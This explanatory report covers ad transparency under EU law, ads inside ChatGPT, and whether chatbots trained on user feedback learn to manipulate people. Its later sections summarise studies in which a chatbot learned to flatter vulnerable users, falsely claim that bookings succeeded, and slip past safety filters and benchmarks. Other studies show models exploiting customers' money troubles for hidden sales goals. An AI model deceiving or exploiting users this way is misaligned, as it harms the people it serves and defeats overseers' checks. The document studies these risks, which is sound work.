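On 3 December 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the DSA in its handling of scam ads. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that the Commission said its investigation had found millions of deceptive ads, which people in the EU had seen billions of times. Among other changes, the Commission wants Meta to identify more reliably who is behind its ads. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide revenue.

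### Political ads after the platforms' ban

When the EU began to require much fuller records of political advertising under Regulation 2024/900, Meta and Google, two of the largest sellers, responded by officially banning political ads there. Meta blamed legal uncertainty and practical difficulties.

Neither ban stopped all political ads. Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou studied the 2026 parliamentary election in Cyprus for the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory, searching the general ad libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for the names of parties and all 753 candidates. On Meta's platforms, they found at least 2,457 political ads that had passed the company's checks, as Carolan (2026) reports in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*. The true number could be higher, because a search for names misses ads that discuss an issue without mentioning a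 candidate or party.

Candidates had bought many of the ads through their official accounts. Meta asked buyers whether an ad was political, but apparently did not check whether the buyer was standing for election. One candidate kept running ads after 19 violations. The researchers identified only one advertiser on Google, which verifies advertisers' identities. They also found five anonymous campaigns that spread falsehoods about candidates and opinion polls in the days before the vote. They could not get the data they needed from X.

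In the Cyprus study, outsiders used a library covering all ads to find and count political ads that the platforms had not labelled as political. Vote Leave's opponents could not have done this in 2016. But if a platform fails to recognise an ad as political, the ad's entry will probably lack the details that only the political rules require, such as spending and the source of the money. The platform may also delete the entry after one year instead of seven.

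The regulation does not cover unpaid posts. Stephenson and colleagues consider this a serious loophole, because politicians can reach large audiences from their own accounts. They cite Călin Georgescu, a Romanian presidential candidate who campaigned heavily on TikTok. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election, finding that his use of the platform's algorithms had got around the electoral law.

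A shift from ads to ordinary posts is not entirely bad for public scrutiny, because rivals and journalists can read a post on a politician's public page and reply to it. Posts that someone has secretly paid for are more of a problem. In Hungary, the civil rights group Liberties found that paid political messages in influencers' ordinary posts did not have to go into the ad repository, so researchers could see little of the practice.

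Hungary also had nobody to enforce the rules. In January 2026, three months after most of the regulation took effect, the justice ministry confirmed that Hungary had not named a responsible authority or set up penalties.

The EU's own repository is meant to collect political ads from different platforms and publishers in one place. The Commission adopted technical rules for it on 9 April 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818*, and a pilot version opened on 12 October. Publishers could choose whether to use the pilot. According to The Brussels Times, they will have to use the repository only after its official launch, and the Commission had not yet announced a launch date.

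### Have libraries made advertisers more careful?

The audits measured whether the records were complete and accurate, not whether they deter anyone. Deterrence is hard to measure by comparing ads from before and after 2018, because there is no full public record of the earlier ones. Fowler and colleagues' comparison of Facebook and television ads cannot show deterrence either, because outsiders could already see both kinds.

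The Cyprus ads suggest that visibility alone is a weak deterrent. Candidates broke Meta's ban under their own names, even though anyone could search the ad library. They may not have cared, since most voters would see nothing shameful in a candidate asking for their support. The people behind the anonymous campaigns had more to hide, but their names were not in the library, so exposing the ads could not damage their reputations.

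Ad libraries had a clearer effect on platforms. Meta deleted scam ads in Japan because regulators were finding them in its library and might impose an expensive rule. The company was identifiable and had a lot to lose. It focused on the ads regulators were most likely to find, as one would expect if it was mainly worried about exposure. Scammers had little reason to change, since a banned advertiser could return with a new account.

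Stephenson and colleagues argue that publishing targeting criteria and funding will not reveal harmful microtargeting unless someone also compares the data that platforms collect about people with the content the platforms send them. They acknowledge that such close supervision could become a tool for censorship.

*Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks*, a study the European Commission published in October 2026, concludes that the DSA has so far failed to make it clearer whether large platforms' measures against harmful advertising work. An outsider can look up a scam ad in a library and see when it ran, but cannot tell how many similar ads the platform stopped or missed.

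## What changes when each person gets newly generated content?

A platform can put a dark ad in a public ad library because the ad is finished before anyone sees it, and one copy shows outsiders what everyone in the audience saw. Newly generated content may not be finished in advance or be the same for each person, so one copy may not show what anyone else saw.

| | Dark ad | Item generated for one person |
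|---|---|---|
| Author | An advertiser who pays for the ad and approves it | Possibly nobody except the system |
| Wording | Fixed in advance | New each time, and may never recur |
| Audience | More than one person | One person |
| Why this person got it | Criteria that apply to a group | Possibly the person's private history |
| Context | Complete in itself | May be one turn in a long conversation |
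| Copy for outsiders | The platform already has one and can publish it | Exists only if the provider or user keeps it, and may reveal private details |

The Vote Leave files contain 1,433 messages, which one person could read in about four hours at ten seconds each. If the campaign had generated a new text for each of the 169 million views, reading them at the same speed would take more than 50 years without a break. Software could do the reading, but someone would first have to collect each text from a separate viewing.

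Conversations are harder still to archive. Suppose an assistant tells a user, "Yes, that tea should be fine for you." The reply looks harmless, but it could be dangerous if she had said earlier that she was pregnant and pregnant women should avoid that tea. An archive of the reply alone would hide the mistake, while one of the whole conversation would disclose her pregnancy.

### Ads inside an answer

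Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, distinguish static ads from generative ones. A static ad looks the same to every viewer, even if an AI system made it. A generative ad is part of an answer the system writes for one user, using material a sponsor has paid to include. In their example, a user asks for the best running shoes under $100, and a new shoe company has paid for the assistant to discuss its product alongside established brands.

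Other kinds of paid influence would be harder to notice. A coding assistant could recommend commercial software instead of a free alternative, an image generator could add recognisable luxury goods to a user's portrait, and a research assistant could favour papers from a publisher that pays. Wu and Bao present these as possibilities and do not report finding them in use.

Regulators can check a static ad, for example by looking for a clear label or asking for the evidence behind a health claim. A generative system's output varies with the wording of the question and with chance, so regulators may not be able to reproduce it. If an assistant makes a false claim in one of every 50 answers to a question, an investigator who asks the question 20 times has about a two in three chance of missing it.

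Wu and Bao therefore want systems to record provenance, or where each part of an answer came from. Each token (a word or part of a word) would get a score between 0 and 1 for every outside source the system used. An auditor could then see, for instance, that a sentence praising a shoe came mainly from the manufacturer's text and hardly at all from reviews.

Such a record would miss any commercial bias the model picked up in training. Wu and Bao warn that a model could pick up this bias if developers train it on users' reactions to sponsored answers without marking those answers as sponsored. The model might then keep favouring a sponsor's product even when none of its sources came from a sponsor.

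They also propose a limit on how much worse ads may make an answer:

$$U(y_{\text{with ad}}) \;\ge\; \alpha \cdot U(y_{\text{without ad}}), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

Here *U* measures how useful an answer *y* is, and α is the share of that usefulness that an answer with ads must keep. If α is 0.9, an answer with ads must be at least 90% as useful as the ad-free answer. To check this, an auditor would also need the ad-free answer, which the user never saw and the system may never have generated.

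### What an archive entry would have to contain

An archive entry that made generated content as easy to examine as a dark ad would need much more information.

| What outsiders want to know | Dark ad | Generated item in a feed | Turn in a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did people see? | One copy | Every version, or a random sample | The same, with everything said earlier |
| Who is responsible? | The payer | The provider, any sponsor, and the instructions each gave the system | The same |
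| Why did this person get it? | Targeting criteria | The personal data that the system used | The same, with what the user typed |
| Which part did someone pay for? | The whole ad | The sponsor's material and where it appears | The same |
| Could the system produce it again? | Not needed, since the ad is fixed | The model version and settings | The same |

A provider could publish some of this, including a sponsor's instructions and the model version, without exposing any user. Outsiders could then see what the sponsor had asked for, but not what the system had generated for any user.

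### How ads in ChatGPT work

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free and low-cost Go plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries by late October, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an estimate that about 60,000 were active at the start of October.

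Advertisers still submit the basic ChatGPT ad as a finished message, but the system chooses who sees it in a new way. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* explains that a model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries for suitable ads. The system then filters and scores the results and holds an auction among the best candidates. If a user asks about a trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products, the orchestrator might look for shoes suited to a hiking trip, although the user never connected the two questions. If the user has left personalisation on, it can also use past conversations.

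Advertisers can suggest where their ads might fit, but these hints do not determine who sees the ads. Advertisers see total views and clicks, but not the conversations or the orchestrator's queries. An archive could therefore list every hint an advertiser gave and still not show why a particular user got the ad. Carah and colleagues imagine someone who tells an assistant that they are stressed and is offered a discount on a case of wine. In such a case, the advertiser's hints might mention only dinner parties.

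Other formats are closer to Wu and Bao's generative ads. Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026) reports that advertisers can have their wording adapted to the conversation and translated automatically. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that speak for a business after a user clicks its ad. Someone looking at a dining table could ask whether it would fit in a particular room. OpenAI labels these chats and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers.

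The buyer of a dark ad knew what the ad said. Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that businesses cannot read what their agents tell customers and learn only the general themes of the conversations. OpenAI builds each agent from the instructions and product data that the business supplies, and does not let businesses bring their own agents. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that a table seats eight, the business can blame OpenAI's model while OpenAI blames the product data. An outsider would need records from both companies to find out which was right.

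### Are these ads in any ad library?

By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have opened a public library of ChatGPT ads. It will soon need one in the EU. On 31 August, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users there, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so it must follow the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the compliance deadline as the end of December.

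Ordinary ChatGPT ads should fit fairly easily into such a library. OpenAI already has the text, the advertiser's name and the dates. It also estimates how many people have seen an ad, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*.

Sponsored Agents are a harder case because the ad could be only the message a user clicks, or it could include everything the agent says afterwards. If OpenAI archives only the message, outsiders won't be able to look up what the agent told users. Businesses can also offer the same agent through ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations without paying. Those conversations may not count as advertising, because the act defines an ad as something a person pays to promote.

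Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and that it is unclear how far the rules cover chats that do not search the web. They still expect the designation to help researchers, who will be able to request data for studies of serious risks to society once the obligations apply in January 2027.

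Google, Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance also offer advertisers AI tools that make or vary ads. At least some of these ads are in public ad libraries, since the 404 Media reporter found Ticketmaster's AI-made series in Facebook's. It is less clear whether the libraries hold every version the tools produce. Carah and colleagues want ad archives to include AI variations and companies to say how they used AI in an ad.

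### When there is no human creator

A sponsored chat at least carries a company's name, but a generated song or video may come from no one except the provider. Burke and Sylvester (2024) argue in *Post-Userist Recommender Systems* that platforms have a financial reason to prefer such content. A platform that distributes music or videos pays part of its revenue to the people who make them. If it generates the material itself, it can keep that money, minus what it spends on software and servers.

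In their manifesto, Burke and Sylvester also criticise their own field. They call research "userist" when it judges a recommender only by how well it serves the user. By that standard, a generated feed is as good as one made by people if users like both equally, so the standard gives a platform no reason to keep human creators. They want researchers to also value the relationship between creators and their audiences.

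The manifesto is short and offers little evidence. It cites only a Wired article about AI music on Spotify to show that platforms have started replacing creators. How much a platform saves by replacing them also depends on computing costs, because a provider that generates a new item for every viewer pays each time, while a musician records a song once for all its listeners. If a thousand views bring in $10 and creators get half, replacing them saves money only if each generated item costs less than half a cent, which is easier to achieve with a short text than with a video.

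Burke and Sylvester also claim that platforms tend to hide their use of generative AI by inventing creators, although they give no examples. If listeners discover that an invented musician's songs copy someone else's, the platform can drop the name and use another. Exposure can then damage only the platform's own reputation.

### Proving that someone was deceived

Courts can punish deception that reputation does not prevent, but someone has to prove it first. In *Deception by Design* (2020), the legal scholar Lauren Willis argues that tailored digital content defeats the usual methods of proof. American law prohibits business practices that are likely to deceive reasonable consumers. It usually does not require proof of intent, but such evidence helps to persuade a court. If software designed the message to maximise profit, there may be no evidence of intent because nobody meant to mislead.

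The best evidence that an ad deceives people is a randomised experiment showing how many it misleads. This works poorly for a message aimed at a certain kind of person at a certain moment, such as someone shopping late at night after bad news, because researchers may be unable to find similar people or recreate the moment. A business may also have thousands of versions of its ads, websites and apps, and Willis thinks that testing even a representative sample would not be feasible. These problems are worse for content made for one person, because the only perfectly suitable test subject is the viewer, who has already seen it.

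Willis suggests that courts look at what customers believe instead of what the business told them. If customers bought something because of a false belief about it, courts would presume that the business that benefited caused the belief. The business could defend itself by showing that the belief came from somewhere else. Alternatively, courts could treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whatever caused the confusion.

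Suppose a survey finds that 600 of 1,000 people who bought a food supplement think doctors have proved it cures colds. Under Willis's approach, a regulator could use that survey as evidence without recovering any of the messages. The approach therefore suits content shown to only one person, which may have disappeared by the time anyone complains. Its main disadvantage is that an honest seller might have to correct a myth it did not start. It also applies only to purchases, so it would not help someone an assistant had misled about an election.

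Deceived customers might also try to sue together. In the United States, people can generally bring a class action for damages only if the questions they share outweigh the ones that differ. According to the official notes to that rule, a fraud case may not qualify if the defendant told people materially different things. A company could use this against customers who had each read a different text. The customers could reply that every text was generated by the same system for the same goal. It is unclear which argument would win, and Willis points out that fine print in contracts often stops consumers from suing at all.

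### Is the provider's reputation enough?

A large provider has far more to lose from exposure than an anonymous creator, as the case of the disturbing YouTube cartoons showed. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) calls protecting users' trust the company's "North Star". Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* says OpenAI decided to keep control of ad placement because a jarring ad in a sensitive conversation could damage that trust.

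Some invented figures show how strong this deterrent could be. If a creator would gain $1,000 from a lie and lose $2,000 when exposed, the lie is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 50%. If a provider would gain $10 million from a misleading practice and lose $1 billion when exposed, the practice is profitable only if that chance is below 1%.

But the provider loses $1 billion only if someone discovers the practice. One bad answer does almost no harm to a service with over a billion weekly users, because it looks like an isolated mistake. So reputation gives a provider a reason to avoid patterns that outsiders are likely to notice. Meta's clean-up of its search results in Japan suggests that a company can respond to this pressure by focusing on what regulators look at.

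Outsiders can easily compare the labels on ChatGPT's ads. AdExchanger reports that OpenAI replaced a shaded box and a prominent "sponsored" notice with a small, unboxed label at the side. OpenAI maintains that its ads are distinct from answers and that people should not have to guess. Concern for its reputation did not keep the label prominent, but AdExchanger could at least see the change and criticise it. Journalists have no comparable way to see what millions of sponsored agents tell their customers.

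Users also need alternatives. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, argues that a few global companies dominate digital media and that their business models often reward engagement and revenue over public welfare. If every major assistant shows ads in much the same way, a disappointed user has little reason to switch.

Another advantage is that the provider controls both generation and moderation. A platform that hosts other people's videos has to find and remove the harmful ones while their makers upload more. A provider that generates the videos can change its model once and improve everything it makes from then on. The drawback is that no independent party checks the output. When YouTube closes a channel, it can blame the channel's owner, but any fault a provider finds in its own output is evidence against the provider. OpenAI, for instance, sells the ads in ChatGPT and also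 vouches for the independence of the chatbot's answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT ads are now open to small businesses* points out that the company had offered no evidence for this claim, and that charging advertisers per click gives it more reason to show ads where people are deciding what to buy.

Outsiders could test the claim by comparing answers to the same questions with and without ads. Users of the free plan can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Researchers would have to repeat each question many times, because the answers also vary by chance.

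Providers can keep complete logs of what an assistant said, whereas no one had such records of door-to-door sales pitches. The public eventually saw the ads of Vote Leave and the Internet Research Agency because Facebook had kept them. But providers decide what to store and who can see it, unless a law or court intervenes. Meta says that it cannot see its assistant's incognito chats. ChatGPT users have a history of the ads they have seen, but they can delete it. OpenAI is also letting two outside firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, check ad placement in pilot projects, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. These checks are meant to keep brands away from unsuitable conversations and do not show whether the ads are true.

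Suspicious users can publish screenshots. These give journalists something to investigate, but a screenshot is easy to fake and may leave out the part of the conversation that explains the answer. People also have no reason to take a screenshot if they believe what they read.

The strongest argument for one-viewer content is that privacy lets people ask for help they would not seek in public. Someone may tell a chatbot about an addiction, a debt or a violent partner because no neighbour or employer will find out. People have long discussed such matters privately with doctors and lawyers, and few people think those conversations should go into a public archive. A tailored answer can also be more useful than a general leaflet.

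Doctors and lawyers, however, have professional duties to the people they advise, and regulators can examine their files after a complaint. People who use an AI assistant may not even know whose interests it serves. An article on the technology site Stuff describes a hypothetical nurse who tells her employer's AI platform that she is exhausted and short of money, then asks it whether to accept extra shifts at reduced pay. Her employer would benefit if the assistant said yes, and the public cannot see the conversation. The article also cites studies that found chatbots' medical and mental health advice problematic almost half the time, so people may be relying on private answers in the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

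When OpenAI began testing ads, it said they could not appear near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. If this works, advertisers cannot directly reach many of the conversations that most need privacy. In the EU, the restriction may depend largely on OpenAI's own policy. The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* explains that the Digital Services Act's ban on targeting ads with sensitive personal data applies to online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

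## Do systems trained on user reactions learn to mislead only some users?

A system trained on each user's reactions can learn to treat a few users differently from the rest when that gets better reactions overall, even if its provider doesn't want to mislead anyone. Researchers showed this in 2024 with simulated users, but no published study appears to have shown it in a product that people use.

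### How an average hides a minority

As a hypothetical example, suppose 98% of an assistant's users want frank advice about their bad habits and 2% want to hear that their habits are harmless. Users rate each answer from 1 to 10.

| What the assistant does | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is frank with everyone | 7 | 5 | 6.96 |
| Flatters everyone | 4 | 9 | 4.10 |
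| Flatters only the 2% | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

If the assistant had to give everyone the same answer, frankness would easily get the higher average. The 98% would keep it frank with the 2% as well, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call discipline. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart gets its best average by flattering only the 2%. The provider sees the average rise from 6.96 to 7.04 and may take this for an improvement.

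Measuring users' welfare instead of their ratings would help less than one might expect. Suppose frank advice leaves every user at 8 out of 10, but the 2% who are flattered instead end up at 2. Those users lose three quarters of their welfare, yet the average across all users falls only from 8 to 7.88, or by 1.5%, which could easily look like an ordinary fluctuation.

To single out the 2%, the system needs some clue about who they are, such as a user's wording or past conversations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn what each user wants, but concedes that such a model could exploit the user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities. It might gradually change the user's preferences to suit someone else's commercial or political aims.

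### Training a chatbot on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training can produce this kind of targeting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all their tests, and trained it on user feedback in four settings.

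| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to keep drinking, stealing or the like | Encourage the user |
| Booking assistance | A request for a flight, hotel, table or ticket, which fails because of an error the user cannot see | Claim that the booking succeeded, or put the user off booking |
| Action advice | Doubts about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
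| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

A second language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs down. They adjusted the chatbot to give more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second. Then they collected new conversations with it and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

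When every simulated user rewarded bad conduct, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. In a more important test, which had a more surprising result, the team mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Most had background profiles describing them as independent, and they did not reward harmful encouragement. The others had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it.

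Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It gave opposite advice to two users whose profiles were almost identical except for their character traits. The result held even when the profiles did not label the vulnerable users as gullible.

The team also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified a harmful reply as good for the user and rarely gave an openly harmful motive, so a provider that searched the reasoning for signs of ill will would have found few. Williams and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

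### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data.

The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with written principles, one that scored harm on a five-point scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In therapy conversations, the filter identified most of the bad replies, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

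In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success, which users would eventually have discovered. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. An outsider would probably see nothing wrong with that reply.

Standard safety tests did not expose the problem either. On public benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a chatbot that had learned to target the vulnerable 2% scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training improved chatbots' benchmark scores without making them much less harmful in therapy conversations, so a provider that relied on the scores could have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

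### How far the simulations can be trusted

This is an early result from artificial conditions. The booking tool failed consistently, and in the action-advice setting the harmful choice gave the simulated user a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions are unrealistic. They tested a vulnerable minority of users only in therapy talk. Nobody knows what share of real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Conversations lasted only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable.

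Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, so the results are not limited to one model. All of these models are small by 2026 standards. A more capable model might be better at recognising vulnerable users, but it might also have had better safety training.

Repeating the study directly with real people would be expensive and hard to justify ethically, as the team points out. Deployed assistants offer only indirect evidence. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 flattered so many people that the problem was obvious, but it might not be obvious if a model flattered only 2% of its users.

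The closest evidence from real people comes from an experiment on political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used 56,283 conversations to train a scoring model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. With freely available models, this shifted people's opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Across the experiments, the training and prompting methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. So choosing replies by their expected effect on people can make them less accurate, although the loss was general rather than confined to vulnerable people.

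### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models take advantage of a customer's weakness when a business tells them what to sell. In one of its 540 scenarios, an airline passenger who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. With a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it used the passenger's lack of money as a reason to take the smaller amount.

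Of the 15 models, 14 followed such goals, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble to advance them. To check whether the weakness itself mattered, the team compared each message with one that said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." In the nine open-source models, a sales goal increased exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for customers with plenty. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

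These models received their goal as an instruction and did not learn it from user reactions, so the experiment does not confirm the 2024 result. It does show that recent models can adapt a sales pitch to a vulnerability someone mentions in a single sentence. This behaviour is avoidable, since GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies.

Such replies are difficult to detect from the outside. In a test where guessing would be right half the time, software that the team trained for the purpose correctly distinguished exploitative replies from others 79% of the time. General-purpose language models averaged at most 62%. The trained software did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were not in its training data.

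User ratings may not reveal the harm. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and co-authors in which AI advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing an inferior option five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful. A provider that trained on those ratings would have rewarded the bad advice.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on questions of public policy, finance and health. The experiments measured separately how often a model tried to manipulate people and whether it succeeded. Such tests can help a provider judge a finished model, but not predict what that model would learn from another round of training on user reactions.

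### Meta's trial of ad text trained on clicks

Meta used people's clicks to train AdLlama, its ad-writing model. As *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* explains, advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture and target audience, so Meta could see which text got more clicks. It trained a scoring model on pairs of these texts, then trained AdLlama to write texts that scored highly. Penalties kept the texts from becoming too long or drifting too far from the original model's style.

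Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers, who created about 640,000 ad variations. A randomly chosen group got AdLlama, and the others got a model that Meta had trained only to imitate good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from less than 1% to about 13%.

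The trial used clicks as a substitute for purchases, which Meta found too rare to give a reliable signal. It did not measure accuracy or buyers' satisfaction.

AdLlama could not have learned to single out vulnerable viewers as the simulated chatbot did, because thousands of people saw each text, its score combined all their reactions, and an advertiser had to select it before it ran. But the trial showed that training on reactions works commercially, which gives companies a reason to extend it. The Meta team suggests using the same method for personalised emails and for customer support agents that learn from satisfaction scores over several rounds of conversation. In those uses, the system could have information about the person whose reaction it was learning from.

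### How much does personal information add to persuasion?

The best-known figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people had short online debates on American political and social issues with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The table shows the odds that a participant moved towards the opponent's view, relative to debates against a person without this information.

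| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% combines the effects of replacing a person with GPT-4 and of giving GPT-4 personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the second effect, a gain of about 48.7% (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487). The 81.2% is often misread as the effect of personalisation alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for instance, cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

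Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally reported this gain as statistically significant, but withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected range is −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment is compatible with a large benefit from personal information or with none.

Larger experiments suggest that the benefit of personalisation is small. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They tested three ways of using personal information: giving the chatbot the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training models on conversations that included personal details, and training a scoring model to take those details into account. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, with a 95% range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point. Telling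 a chatbot to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

An earlier experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage in having GPT-4 tailor messages to the reader rather than write generic ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with their critics that this did not settle the matter, and said that later models might do better. A short review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites other studies that found benefits from tailoring messages to people's personalities or values.

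Chatbots can persuade people better than skilled humans can without relying on personal profiles. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with opponents who included champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The models, which were instructed to provide information, changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The likely reason is the number of checkable claims they made, about 37 per conversation. When the team limited the models to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

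The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. The effects also faded, with the average shift falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team contacted again five to ten months later.

### Why a small gain does not solve the problem

These experiments measured average effects, which could again hide a much larger effect on a minority. A gain of 0.43 points could mean 0.43 for everyone, or 21.5 for 2% of people and nothing for the rest. There is no sign of such an extreme split. In the 2026 experiments, the models had a statistically significant advantage over people, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points, in 45 of the 49 groups of participants examined. But these were broad demographic, political and psychological groups, and nobody had trained the models to look for people who were unusually easy to influence.

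Some of the harm also involves no change of opinion, so a study of political persuasion would not detect it. A system can harm a user who already wants to keep gambling just by encouraging them, and a false booking confirmation does damage because the user has no reason to doubt it.

Critics cannot correct a claim in a private message they never see, even if the chatbot knows nothing about the listener and the claim isn't tailored to their personality. These outside checks matter more because people have difficulty spotting false claims themselves. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* makes a related point about medical information. A chatbot combines its sources into a single answer for one user, and outsiders find it harder to see what it left out than to inspect the order of search results.

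The small gain from personal information may make the problem easier to solve for written messages, because a campaign that had to publish one text for everyone would give up little by leaving that information out. But in the 2025 experiments, chatbots were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed 200-word message. Even a campaign that knew nothing about its audience would have a strong reason to prefer private conversations to a public text.

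## How do harms in private AI content come to light?

Harm in AI content that only one person sees usually comes to light because someone shares a record of the private exchange. The table lists five cases where this happened, then one where a chatbot's replies were public from the start.

| Case | What people were shown | Who noticed | How it became public | How long it took | What the provider did |
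|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple news summaries, late 2024 | False headlines under publishers' names | iPhone users, then the BBC | A journalist's post, then a BBC complaint | Days | Declined to comment, then suspended news summaries a month later |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Excessive flattery and agreement | Users and OpenAI's own staff | Screenshots and complaints online | About three days | Withdrew the update |
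| *Raine v. OpenAI*, August 2025 | Encouragement of suicide, according to the family | The parents, after their son's death | A lawsuit | Four and a half months after the death | Announced improvements but contested the claims |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Unknown, since the leak contained rules and no conversations | Reuters, from a leaked document | A news investigation | Unknown | Removed some rules after Reuters asked about them |
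| Instacart prices, December 2025 | Different prices for the same item | Volunteers comparing screens | A published study | Three months after the test, possibly years after the practice began | Ended its price tests |
| Grok on X, July 2025 | Praise for Hitler | Anyone reading X | It was already public | Less than a day | Stopped the replies and apologised |

### Screenshots of a flattering chatbot

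On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained about its flattery and posted examples online. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test reported by Bloomberg, in which the chatbot gave a user who pretended to have an eating disorder the affirmations they asked for, which celebrated hunger and dizziness.

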